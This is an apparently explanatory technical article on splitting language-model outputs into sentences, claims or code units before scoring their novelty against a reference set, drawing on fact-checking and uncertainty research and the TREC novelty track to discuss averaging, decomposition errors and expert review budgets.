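# Splitting model outputs into claims, reasoning steps or code units before scoring their novelty

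## What is a novelty score, and why compute it on parts of an output?

A novelty score measures how much a piece of text differs from a body of text already treated as familiar. Researchers use these scores to study how much a language model copies from its training data and to detect inputs that differ from anything in that data. The scores can also help people decide which of a model's outputs to read. A model can produce ten thousand answers, code patches or reasoning traces in the time a specialist needs to judge fifty, so a person or a rule has to pick the fifty.

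The simplest rule is to score each output as a whole and send the highest-scoring ones to the expert. This can miss a long output that is mostly routine, such as a 25-sentence summary with only one sentence unlike anything in the familiar material. The alternative is to divide the output first and score the pieces. Dividing the output is called *segmentation*, each separately scored piece is a *unit*, and the size of the units is the *granularity*. The smallest possible unit is a token, the word or word fragment that a language model handles at one time, and the largest is the whole output. Units of intermediate size include lines of code, sentences, single factual claims, reasoning steps, functions and fixed-length chunks.

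### Filling a fixed review budget

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) sets out the selection problem formally. A deployer holds N answers and has the capacity to review M of them. A score ranks the answers, the M at the suspicious end go to the reviewer, and a random draw settles ties at the cutoff. Only the order matters. Doubling every score, or taking its logarithm, leaves the same M answers in the reviewer's queue, so the scores need no calibration for this purpose. (The paper ranks by a score whose low end is suspicious; with novelty the high end is.)

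Rescaling preserves the order of the scores as long as the same increasing transformation applies to all of them. A rescaling that differs between kinds of text can change the order, and this may be necessary when units differ in length. If short sentences score high just because they are short, they will fill the queue. *Calibration against a reference* corrects for this by rescaling each score relative to the scores that ordinary text of the same length and kind receives.

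The highest-ranked items are also not necessarily the ones that most deserve an expert's time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, how much it matters and how much the review costs. Novelty measures none of these, but it is useful because past reviews and existing checks have had the least chance to catch errors in unfamiliar material.

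### The reference set and three ways to measure distance from it

A novelty score is meaningful only relative to a chosen *reference set*, the body of text or earlier outputs that counts as familiar. This set might be a model's entire pretraining corpus, last month's outputs, or only the outputs an expert has already approved. For example, a sentence about enzyme kinetics is familiar relative to the pretraining corpus but may be very unfamiliar relative to last month's outputs if users asked about tax law that month.

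One family of scores looks for the nearest familiar text. It relies on an *embedding*, a vector that represents a text, placed so that similar texts lie close together. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define novelty as the smallest cosine distance between an output and any document in the training corpus. Written for a unit $u$, a reference set $R$ and an embedding function $\phi$, the score is

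$$N_{\text{near}}(u) = \min_{d \in R} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(u), \phi(d))\bigr).$$

A paraphrase of a reference text scores near 0 even if it shares few words with the original. Searching a whole corpus takes a lot of resources. The embeddings and indexes for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data, came to about 20 terabytes. Davydov and colleagues first retrieve 100 candidate passages per output, then cut the output and candidates into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens and compare those with a finer model. They divide each similarity by the median similarity for held-out human text of the same chunk size. This division is needed to compare scores across chunk sizes, where it changes rankings, but it changes no rankings within one chunk size and subject area.

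The second measure replaces the search with a summary of the reference set. Fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the reference embeddings, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measure how far a unit's embedding $z$ lies from the mean, scaled by how much the reference texts themselves spread in that direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, write it without the usual square root:

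$$\text{MD}(z) = (z - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

In one dimension, the square root of this is the number of standard deviations between the text and the mean. The distance takes little compute, but it assumes that a single mean can represent all familiar text. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that this assumption fails in text generation, where the embeddings form several clusters. The mean can then fall in the empty space between clusters, so a text there would score as ordinary even though it resembles none of the references.

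Average *surprisal* needs no embeddings. Surprisal is the negative log probability that a language model gives to a token. For a unit of $|u|$ tokens $y_t$, in an output written in response to a prompt $x$,

$$S(u) = -\frac{1}{|u|} \sum_{t \in u} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The implicit reference set is the text the scoring model was trained on. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the same average and so ranks texts in the same order.

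Surprisal is the easiest of the three to obtain, but in some settings it is a poor guide to novelty. Ren and colleagues tested whether various scores could pick out a summarisation model's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles after the model had been fine-tuned on BBC articles. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mahalanobis distance on the output embeddings reached 0.944. Perplexity reached only 0.424, worse than guessing, because it was generally lower for summaries of the unfamiliar articles than for summaries of BBC articles. One common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a fluent sentence unrelated to the article.

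Part of the trouble is that an improbable token need not be a strange one. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, use the example of a bridge deal. Every possible deal has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁸, and yet no one is astonished to be holding cards. Text has the same feature. After "I was born in", a village name is improbable because thousands of names share the probability; between "New" and "City", anything except "York" is odd. Their measure adds up how much more probable each alternative was than the token that actually occurred:

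$$\xi(p_i) = \sum_j \max(0,\; p_j - p_i).$$

If three possible tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, their oddballness values are 0, 0.45 and 0.85. A hundred equally likely tokens would each score 0. Oddballness detected grammatical errors better than plain probability did for every model tried, though by small margins (for example, an F-score of 40.5 against 38.9 for GPT2-XL). Grammatical errors are a narrow kind of anomaly, so this result supports the caveat about surprisal more than it supports using oddballness as a novelty score.

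### Segmentation, unit scoring, aggregation

Any of these scores can be computed on a whole output or on its parts. Scoring parts takes three stages, which *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) sets out in a compact notation. The paper's scores estimate how likely a statement is to be correct, but the same stages apply when the scores measure novelty instead.

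1. *Segmentation.* A function $\delta_g$ takes an output $y$ and returns its units at granularity $g$. It may cut the text at sentence boundaries, or a language model may rewrite the text as a list of atomic claims, meaning statements of a single fact that a reader can understand and check on their own.
2. *Unit scoring.* A function $c_g$ gives each unit a number in the light of some evidence $E$. For Bouchard and colleagues the evidence is usually a batch of other answers that the model gave to the same prompt. For a novelty score it is the reference set.
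3. *Aggregation.* A function $A$ turns the unit scores into one score or decision for the output. It could be the mean, the maximum, or a count of the units above a threshold.

To *flag* a unit or an output means to mark it for expert review because its score passes a threshold. A pipeline can flag at either level, and doing both has some practical value because a flagged sentence shows the reviewer where to look.

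Scoring an output as a whole still involves these stages, but makes them less visible. Average surprisal scores each token as a unit, then takes the mean. The output embedding of Ren and colleagues is also an average, in this case of the model's internal vectors for each token. Combining many vectors into one this way is called *pooling*. So the practical choice is usually between averaging everything and looking at the parts before averaging.

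### What averaging does to one odd sentence

Suppose an output has $n$ units, and an ordinary unit's score is a fixed baseline plus random noise with standard deviation $s$, independent across units. Suppose also that one unit's score is shifted by $D$.

Looked at alone, that unit stands out by $D/s$ standard deviations. In the average, the displacement shrinks to $D/n$, because the other $n-1$ units contribute nothing to it. The noise shrinks too, but only to $s/\sqrt{n}$, because independent errors partly cancel. The average therefore stands out by

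$$\frac{D/n}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{D}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

If one sentence in the 25-sentence summary is displaced by $10s$, it stands out by 10 standard deviations when scored on its own. The summary's average moves by only $0.4s$ against noise of $0.2s$, so the summary as a whole stands out by 2 standard deviations. If the noise follows a normal curve, about one in 44 ordinary outputs would score at least that high by chance, which would produce more than two hundred false positives among ten thousand outputs.

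Averaging can also detect a shift that unit scores miss. If the whole text is in a slightly unfamiliar register, the scores of all 25 sentences might shift by $0.5s$, or half a standard deviation, which is too little for any single sentence to stand out. The average also shifts by $0.5s$, but its noise is only $0.2s$, so it moves by 2.5 standard deviations.

If an anomaly shifts $k$ of the $n$ units by $D$ each, the average stands out by $kD/(s\sqrt{n})$ and each shifted unit by $D/s$. The average is therefore better at detecting the anomaly when $k$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$, which with 25 units means at least six. This comparison slightly overstates how well the unit scores do, because the highest of 25 noisy scores is high even when nothing is wrong. To match the false alarm rate of a cutoff of 2 on the average, the highest unit score needs a cutoff of about 3.1, which a displacement of 10 easily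 exceeds but a displacement of 2.5 doesn't reach.

All of this leans on independence, and the sentences of one text are not independent. They share a topic, an author's style and a vocabulary, and surprisal is conditional on the preceding text, so that an odd sentence alters the scores of those after it. If every pair of units has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average becomes

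$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}},$$

which for $n = 25$ and a modest $\rho = 0.2$ is $0.48s$ where it had been $0.2s$.

| Anomaly in an output of 25 units | One affected unit alone | Average, independent noise | Average, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit displaced by 10s | 10 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Every unit displaced by 0.5s | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

*(Each entry is the number of standard deviations by which the score stands out.)*

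Correlation makes the average less reliable in both rows. With $\rho = 0.2$, the noise in the average never falls below about $0.45s$, however many units the text has. The value for the lone unit stays at 10, and it rises slightly if the unit is compared with its neighbours in the same output, because the noise they share cancels out. The case for averaging therefore depends on independent noise much more than the case for looking at individual units does.

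Local anomalies are harder to detect in embeddings because each of the hundreds of dimensions adds noise. If the reference embeddings are Gaussian with 512 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary text averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A unit displaced by 10 standard deviations in one direction adds 100 to its squared distance, which is about 3 standard deviations of that distance. Averaging the 25 distances weakens the signal to 0.6 standard deviations. Pooling the 25 vectors before measuring a single distance weakens it further, to about 0.1, because the displaced unit then adds only 4 to the squared distance.

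A test on errors supports that ordering. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found that Mahalanobis distance on one pooled embedding ranked poor answers little better than chance on most datasets, while the average of per-token distances did better on nearly all of them. The arithmetic above is one possible reason, but the two versions also take their mean and spread from different reference embeddings, which could also explain the difference.

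### Novelty is neither error nor uncertainty

The test by Vazhentsev and colleagues used a novelty-type score to find wrong answers, which makes sense only if novelty and error occur together, and often they don't. For example, the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains is false but familiar, while a correct proof of an open conjecture is true and, when it first appears, new. Novelty depends on how a text compares with a reference set, error on whether the text matches the world, and uncertainty on how widely a model spreads its probability over alternatives.

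*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) found that familiarity and truth are only loosely connected. The researchers indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of training data behind the RedPajama models, counted how often the word sequences in questions and answers occurred there, and checked the answers against three question-answering benchmarks. Frequent wording in the question predicted a correct answer only weakly in open-domain questions (AUROC about 0.6), and not at all where the model had to extract the answer from a given passage. Very frequent answers were often false, apparently because the model was falling back on stock phrases. In the extraction task, however, frequent answers were more likely to be correct, so even the direction of the relation depends on the task.

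The opposite mistake is to treat novelty as creativity. Davydov and colleagues warn that a nonsensical output is trivially novel, and they kept only outputs that passed a correctness check in their benchmark analysis. One of their examples suggests that the analysis depends heavily on how reliable this check is. A base model, asked what happens when someone swallows gum, answered that it is not harmful, while the instruction-tuned version warned of a blocked digestive system. The second answer was much further from the training data, and both passed as correct even though they contradict each other.

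Uncertainty is also different from novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, while an ordinary photograph with two objects in it can leave a classifier unsure. Most of their experiments use images, but in one they trained a model to judge how pairs of sentences relate, then gave it pairs from two other datasets. When they set the uncertainty threshold to accept 95% of the familiar pairs, more than 90% of the unfamiliar ones also passed. Similarly, when the model that wrote a text also scores it, low surprisal may only reflect that model's confidence. A separate scoring model comes closer to measuring novelty.

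Novelty and quality are sometimes related. Ren and colleagues compared an embedding-based novelty score with human ratings of summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.053, close to zero, on familiar kinds of articles, but rose to 0.385 when they combined familiar and unfamiliar sources. This was probably because the score distinguished the two kinds of sources and the model wrote worse summaries of the unfamiliar ones. The score was useful for detecting unfamiliar sources, but gave almost no help in choosing between good and bad summaries of familiar ones.

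If the reference set contains only good answers, distance from it is still a novelty score by definition, but it also partly detects errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues got their best results when they built the reference set only from answers that had passed a quality test. On two datasets, this raised their ranking measure, on which 0 is random and 1 is perfect, by 0.2 to 0.3 over a reference set of unfiltered answers.

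### Borrowing evidence about segmentation

Few studies compare novelty scores across units, so much of the evidence on segmentation comes from fact-checking and uncertainty estimation. Some of this evidence transfers easily to novelty scoring because those fields split outputs into the same sentences and claims, using the same tools. If a splitting model drops a qualifier or leaves a pronoun without its noun, the damaged claim reaches the novelty scorer just as it would reach a fact-checker. Averaging also works the same way whatever the scores measure.

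Findings about which unit works best for fact-checking transfer much less safely to novelty scoring. A factual error, such as a wrong date, usually sits in one statement, which favours small units. But an output may be novel because it combines two well-known findings, and a list of separate claims loses that connection. Fact-checking also works on reworded claims, whereas surprisal depends on the wording, so after a rewrite it partly measures the style of the model that did the rewriting.

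Fact-checking studies can label each claim as supported or unsupported by a source, then test which unit best recovers those labels. Few such labels exist for the novelty of individual units, and they would change with the reference set. A finding that claims work better than sentences for detecting false statements is therefore a reason to try claims first when scoring novelty, but any gain still has to be measured on novelty itself.

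## How is prose split into claims, and what errors does the splitting make?

Before a claim can receive a score, something has to extract it from the text. The rule or model that does this is the *decomposer*, and different decomposers give very different units. Three of them would turn the following passage, about the cholesterol drug simvastatin, into two units, four and nine:

> Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down simvastatin. It can therefore raise the level of the drug in the blood.

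### One passage, three methods

A rule-based sentence splitter divides text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, with exceptions for decimal points and abbreviations such as "Dr." It needs no language model and doesn't change the wording. It splits this passage into its two sentences, so the first unit still contains several facts, and the second begins with "It" but doesn't include the noun that "It" refers to.

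A prompted decomposer is a language model instructed to list the facts in a text. Min and colleagues popularized the method in 2023 with FActScore, which measures how many of the facts in a generated text are supported by a knowledge source. Their prompt contains eight worked examples, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025). *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt to check veterinary answers against their cited sources. The prompt contains the statement to split and the text before it, with instructions to list facts that each stand alone and can be checked independently. Given the grapefruit passage, a prompted decomposer could return the four claims in the table, but a different model, or a second run of the same one, might return three or five.

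*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for claim-level uncertainty estimates, uses a segmenter that works in three steps without a language model.

1. A standard word tokenizer divides the text into words and punctuation marks.
2. The segmenter goes through these in order and starts a new unit at every punctuation mark or stopword, meaning a function word such as "the", "of" or "can". Where several come in a row, it starts only one unit. It also starts a new unit after any word that ends in a full stop.
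3. It converts the starting points into positions in the model's own token sequence, so that each unit is a list of tokens the model produced.

| Method | Units |
|---|---|
| Sentence splitter | Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down simvastatin. / It can therefore raise the level of the drug in the blood. |
| Prompted decomposer (one plausible output) | Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme. / The enzyme is in the gut. / The enzyme breaks down simvastatin. / Grapefruit juice can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood. |
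| MUCH segmenter (rules applied by hand) | Grapefruit juice blocks / an enzyme / in the gut / that breaks / down simvastatin. / It can therefore raise / the level / of the drug / in the blood. |

The decomposer correctly replaced "It" and "the drug" with names in the fourth claim. But it did not identify the enzyme in the second and third claims, and it omitted "therefore".

The MUCH units look odder. "Down" is on the stopword list, so the segmenter splits the verb "breaks down" and produces the unit "down simvastatin", which is not a claim in any ordinary sense. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their claims often make no sense on their own. They built the segmenter for short factual answers, which averaged 24.5 tokens and 5.3 units, or fewer than five tokens per unit. On such answers the rule can isolate an error. For example, it splits "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" into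 "The first Carolingian king" and "was Clovis", which puts the false part in its own unit.

### What makes a claim atomic

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, define an atomic claim as a minimal fact about a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. They take the idea from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and ask for four properties:

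- *Indivisible.* Nobody can break the claim into simpler ones without losing meaning.
- *Faithful in meaning.* It keeps enough of the original to exclude contradictions and ambiguities.
- *Checkable.* It states a fact worth verifying, and not an opinion or a piece of common sense.
- *Independent of context.* A reader can judge its truth without the surrounding text.

These demands conflict. "The enzyme breaks down simvastatin" is about as small as a claim can get, but the reader needs context to know which enzyme is meant. Expanding it to "The gut enzyme that grapefruit juice blocks breaks down simvastatin" lets it stand alone, but it then contains three facts. Gunjal and Durrett argued in 2024 that atomic claims tend to be too small and too dependent on context for fact-checking, and Kartáč and colleagues cite that argument as their reason for showing the decomposer the preceding text.

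Splitting a sentence into small claims can also misrepresent it when the sentence is about a combination of factors. One veterinary answer stated that advanced age together with a structural brain lesion signifies a higher risk of early death. The decomposer returned that claim along with two that the answer had not made: that advanced age signifies a higher risk, and that a lesion does.

There is also no obvious point at which a claim can't be split further. When Kartáč and colleagues reviewed their own pipeline's claims, they faulted one for describing a study as prospective, randomised and double-blinded, because each attribute could have been a separate claim. Lu and colleagues measure the size of a claim as *atomicity*, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts it contains, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. They then had a model split single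 facts about a poetry collection called *The String* into pieces such as "String exists" and "String is a collection", which they assign atomicity −1. These pieces are still statements, but they convey almost no information.

Requiring claims to be checkable suits fact-checking better than novelty scoring. The annotators who applied the four properties to 500 Chinese answers first sorted the 2,907 sentences by type. They extracted 4,956 claims from the 2,484 factual sentences, about two per sentence, and set aside the other 15%, which included 258 opinions and 64 instructions. Opinions and instructions can be novel even though they have no truth value to check. A strange instruction in an otherwise routine answer may be what an expert should see, but a decomposer built for fact-checking would discard it before scoring.

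Other papers set different requirements for claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) replaces indivisibility with whatever claim size the verifier (the model that checks the claims) handles best. It also requires coverage, meaning that the claims together must capture every checkable fact in the sentence. Without coverage, a list of flawless claims can leave out the only new one. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) adds a ban on near-duplicates, which it detects by the similarity of the claims' embeddings. Novelty scoring needs this ban too, since three versions of one strange claim could take three places in a review queue.

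### Cutting the text or rewriting it

The sentence splitter and the MUCH segmenter divide the text without changing its words, while a prompted decomposer rewrites it as claims in newly generated text. Whether a unit keeps the original wording largely determines which novelty scores it can receive.

To compute surprisal for a unit cut from the output, the scorer only has to average existing numbers, because each token keeps the probability the model gave it given the preceding text. A rewritten claim has no such numbers. In "Grapefruit juice can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood", for example, "simvastatin" replaces "the drug" in the original. The original model assigned no probability to "simvastatin" in that sentence and produced no internal activations for it, so scores that rely on activations are also unavailable.

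One fix is to map each claim back to the tokens it came from. Fadeeva and colleagues did this in 2024, and Dentan and colleagues report that about 5% of the claims could not be mapped. Even when the mapping succeeds, claims can share tokens. "Grapefruit juice" in the example passage belongs to two claims, so its surprisal would count twice. Another fix is to have a second model score each claim on its own. This always produces a score, but the score reflects both the decomposer's style and the missing context, because a drug's name is harder to predict in an isolated sentence than in a paragraph about that drug.

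Rewriting affects embeddings less because they represent meaning more than wording, but wording still has some effect. Decomposers tend to produce short, plain statements, so if the reference set consists of whole paragraphs, every claim may look somewhat distant from it simply because of its length and form. Putting the reference texts through the same decomposer should remove most of that difference. This is an inference from how embeddings behave; the fact-checking experiments do not test it.

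Cutting has the opposite weakness, since an embedding of a fragment such as "down simvastatin." would represent little beyond the name of the drug. Dentan and colleagues had the same problem with methods that rely on *entailment*, where one text, if true, makes another true. Models trained to judge entailment are designed for full sentences, so the researchers supplied the eight tokens on either side of each token they scored.

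Scores that need only token probabilities had less trouble with the fragments. Plain token likelihood separated false units from true ones with an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.772 for the best entailment-based method. These results concern error rather than novelty, and they come from relatively clear cases, because the benchmark keeps only answers on which two labelling models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, agreed about every unit. The answers it dropped were longer on average. Still, the results suggest that fragments too short to mean much can carry a usable signal when each token keeps its original context. Short units cut directly from the text therefore suit surprisal, while rewritten claims suit embeddings or entailment. Whole sentences work with either kind of score, which is a good reason to use them despite their unresolved pronouns.

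### How splitting errors would change a novelty score

Decomposers omit statements, invent others, change their meaning, leave references unresolved, and split the text too finely or too coarsely. Fact-checking studies measure how these errors affect verdicts. Their effects on novelty scores are inferred here from how the scores work.

A statement that the decomposer omits gets no score. If a pipeline ranks outputs by their highest-scoring unit, an omission can hide novelty by lowering an output's score, but it can never raise the score. If the pipeline averages the unit scores instead, an omission can also raise the result, because dropping a routine statement increases the average.

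Partial omissions, in which a decomposer may keep a statement but drop a name, date or quantity from it, are harder to notice. Tran and colleagues measured how many of a text's names, dates and quantities reappear in the list of claims. Across four language models, the share was between 0.94 and 1.00 on social-media and Wikipedia sentences but fell as low as 0.824 on news text. Rare names and exact figures often distinguish a statement from familiar ones, so losing them would usually lower the statement's novelty score.

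Invention has the reverse effect on the highest unit score, since an extra unit can raise it or leave it unchanged but never lower it. If an invented claim is flagged as novel, an expert who follows up will find that the model never made the statement. Many invented claims are probably commonplace, though, and these would cause no flag and would lower the average score. One of the veterinary examples falls between invention and a change of meaning. A sentence stated that evidence for low-dose ketamine in horses with abdominal pain is limited, and the decomposer turned this remark about evidence into a claim about practice, that low-dose ketamine is used for abdominal pain in horses. Whether the new claim looks more novel than the original depends on what the reference set contains about ketamine.

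Drift in meaning can thus raise or lower a score, but losing a connection between two facts should mostly lower it, unless the connection is well known, like the one behind the missing "therefore" in the grapefruit passage. Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this loss by instructing their decomposer to identify causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before it extracts claims, and to preserve those relations.

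Unresolved references would affect embeddings and surprisal differently. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a decomposer splits a sentence about Albert Einstein's 1905 theory and his Nobel Prize, and one of the resulting claims is "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". The embedding of this claim is close to those of sentences about any laureate, so an unusual claim about an unusual person would look more familiar than it should. Surprisal would probably rise, because "1921" is harder to predict after "He" than after "Albert Einstein". Their check on names and dates gives the split sentence a perfect score because Einstein's name appears in the other claim, and only a separate test for pronouns catches the problem.

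Splitting too far has two opposing effects. Individual scores fall because the pieces become trivial, and a statement such as "String exists" has close neighbours in almost any reference set. But the highest score tends to rise by chance as the number of units grows. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the highest of two scores lies on average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 8 lies 1.4 above, and the highest of 23 lies 1.9 above. A long list of trivial claims can therefore outrank a short list of substantial ones. Very short units cut from the text are also noisy because a single rare word can dominate their average surprisal. For example, "Down simvastatin." would score high in almost any text.

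When prose is split too little, averaging again dilutes the novelty score, but combinations of claims stay together, so this is the only splitting error that might sometimes help.

Tran and colleagues detect compound claims by parsing each claim and looking for a second clause, for example two verbs that each have their own subject. In a manual sample of 200 claims, the parser wrongly flagged 4%, while a simple search for "and", "but", "because" and "so" wrongly flagged 19%. Automatic repair cut the rate of compound claims by 47 to 100%, but that figure somewhat overstates the improvement because the same parser both triggers the repair and measures the result. Asking the language model to repair its own list is riskier because it can create new compound claims while fixing old ones, and the researchers allow it one attempt.

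### Error rates and effects measured in fact-checking

Kartáč and colleagues made the most direct count of splitting errors. They examined 120 randomly chosen segments of veterinary answers, most about a sentence long, and the claims Gemini 3 Flash had extracted from them. Eleven segments (9%) had a problem. The meaning had changed in five, the claims needed further splitting in three, a reference was unresolved in two, and one contained uninformative claims. They found no omitted or invented content, but such errors could easily go unseen in a sample of 120 if they affected up to about 2.5% of segments.

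To measure how much these errors affected the final score, they corrected the faulty claims by hand and reran the rest of the pipeline. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of a segment's content that the cited sources support, with potentially harmful content weighted more heavily. The scores of the faulty segments changed by 0.07 on average, and only three changed by more than 0.1. Across all 120 segments, the average change was 0.006.

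This is more reassuring for someone computing an average support score than for someone looking for the strangest claim. In the full dataset a segment yields about four claims, and averaging their scores dampens an error in any one. Ranking by the highest unit score does not. Errors also accumulate over a long answer. If they were independent, at a rate of 9% per segment, an answer of 25 segments would contain two or three faulty segments on average, and about nine in ten such answers would contain at least one.

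The rate probably doesn't hold for every decomposer. Kartáč and colleagues judged their own system, with a recent model that could see the preceding text. They also report less favourable findings by Huang and colleagues, who tested older methods on medical answers in 2025. In those tests, FActScore's prompt produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims, while two more selective methods, VeriScore and CORE, often left claims out.

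In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether splitting improves fact-checking. Tang and colleagues, who introduced the MiniCheck verifier that year, concluded that language models could check facts well without it. Wanner and colleagues found that the effect depended on the decomposition method. Hu and colleagues traced the differences to how the method defines a claim and how it matches claims with evidence, and found that weaker verifiers gained more from splitting than stronger ones.

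Lu and colleagues showed that the instructions given to a decomposer can greatly affect verification accuracy. They had one model decompose single-fact claims from the search assistant PerplexityAI under four sets of instructions, and one verifier then judged the results using retrieved passages. Accuracy was 0.76 with the instructions from the WiCE dataset, 0.56 with FActScore's, and 0.24 with those that Wanner and colleagues had based on Russell's philosophy.

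The likely cause is the rule for combining verdicts, which counts a claim as true only if every piece of it passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true pieces, independently of one another. It will then reject 10% of true sentences split into two pieces and 43% of those split into 11. A novelty pipeline that flags an output whenever any unit scores above a fixed threshold has the same weakness, so finer splitting would produce more false alarms.

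Lu and colleagues also tested which claim size suits a verifier best. They merged single facts step by step into larger claims and measured each verifier's confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". The best size varied. With retrieved passages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact verification did best with four facts at a time. They then trained a controller that keeps splitting a claim as long as the verifier's confidence is likely to grow. On PerplexityAI claims with two or four facts, accuracy rose by 0.12 on average.

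Confidence also rose on ChatGPT claims of the same sizes, but accuracy mostly fell below that of the older methods. Part of this shortfall may be an artefact, because for four-fact claims, six combinations of older instructions and verifier settings have exactly the same accuracy, 0.835. They would get this result if they rejected every claim and 83.5% of the claims were false. Even so, confidence was a poor proxy for accuracy. Likewise, tuning the size of units to make a novelty score look sharper may not make it more accurate.

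Magomere and colleagues compared decomposers across six test settings, from single sentences to long chatbot answers. They trained their own decomposer, an 8-billion-parameter model, with rewards for both correct verdicts and well-formed claims.

| Decomposer | Claims per input, on average | Verification score (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 0.655 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 0.698 |
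| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 0.718 |
| Lu and colleagues' controller | 1.7 | 0.659 |

*(Macro-F1 is a measure of correct verdicts that gives true and false inputs equal weight.)*

Decomposers in the middle of the range did best, but claim size is only part of the explanation. The second and third decomposers produce almost the same number of claims and still differ by two points, so claim quality matters as well. Lu and colleagues' controller also received whole answers, while the others received single sentences. The average for FActScore's prompt is high largely because of one dataset of long answers, from each of which it extracted more than 70 claims. The comparison supports avoiding extremes, but it gives no reason to think that eight claims would be the right number elsewhere.

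The evidence a verifier compares each claim with can matter as much as the splitting. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims with a FActScore-style prompt, then checked the claims manually. Annotators labelled each smaller claim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. Under several conditions, the language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true.

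When the model was given the whole rumour and all its evidence, its macro-F1 was 0.564. Adding the small claims and their correct labels, with the full evidence repeated after each claim, gave 0.587, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairing each small claim with only its own evidence raised the score to 0.627, a clear gain. But this gain depended on the labels, which reveal much of the answer. With matched evidence but no labels, the score fell to 0.549, lower than with the whole rumour. On a second dataset, which had neither labels nor matched evidence, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

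Novelty scoring has no equivalent of the labels, but its reference set corresponds to the evidence. A nearest-neighbour score finds separate reference material for each claim, much as the annotators did. A score that compares every claim with one summary of all the reference texts is closer to repeating the same evidence each time. If the finding carries over to novelty scoring, splitting should help the nearest-neighbour score more. This should be tested before anyone relies on it, because the result for matched evidence without labels was weak.

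## How well does scoring claims for novelty work?

Most of the evidence on splitting comes from fact-checking, but several groups have split texts into parts and scored each part for novelty. They began by scoring sentences for news search in the early 2000s, and switched to claims once language models could extract them.

### The search for new sentences

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared experiments on search run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, held a "novelty track" from 2002 to 2004. *Novelty Detection* (Soboroff and Harman, 2005) is the organisers' account of it. Participants received a topic, such as the arrest of Augusto Pinochet in London, and up to 25 relevant news articles in date order, already split into sentences. Their systems had to return every sentence that was relevant to the topic and contained information absent from everything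 before it. The reference set was therefore the earlier part of the same collection, and excluded anything a reader might know from elsewhere.

The organisers chose sentences because nearly every news article contains something new, so a yes-or-no verdict on a whole article would rarely help. Likewise, if almost all long model outputs contain some new detail, a reviewer learns little from hearing that one is "novel".

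The 2002 data was unusable. Most assessors worked on topics that other people had written, and they marked a median of only 2% of sentences as relevant. They marked 93% of those as new, which left almost no repetition to detect. In 2003 and 2004 the assessors wrote their own topics, and a second assessor judged each topic independently.

| Median across topics | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences marked relevant | 39% | 20% |
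| Relevant sentences next to another relevant one | 91% | 70% |
| Relevant sentences marked new | 68% | 40% |
| New sentences that the second assessor also marked | 56% | 35% |

Assessors mostly picked runs of neighbouring sentences and disagreed a lot, and both findings matter for the choice of unit. The runs had a mean length of more than four sentences in 2003, so what assessors found worth reading was often a passage. Part of the disagreement was about relevance, since a sentence that the second assessor thought irrelevant could not count as new. But judging novelty also depends on remembering everything read so far, and people differ in how well they do that.

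The systems marked far too many sentences as relevant and new. In 2004 the average entry returned 41% of all sentences, while the assessors chose 8.4%. Soboroff and Harman suggest that methods designed for whole documents were too coarse for this task, because words like "Pinochet" and "Chile" appeared in nearly every sentence but only a few sentences were about the arrest.

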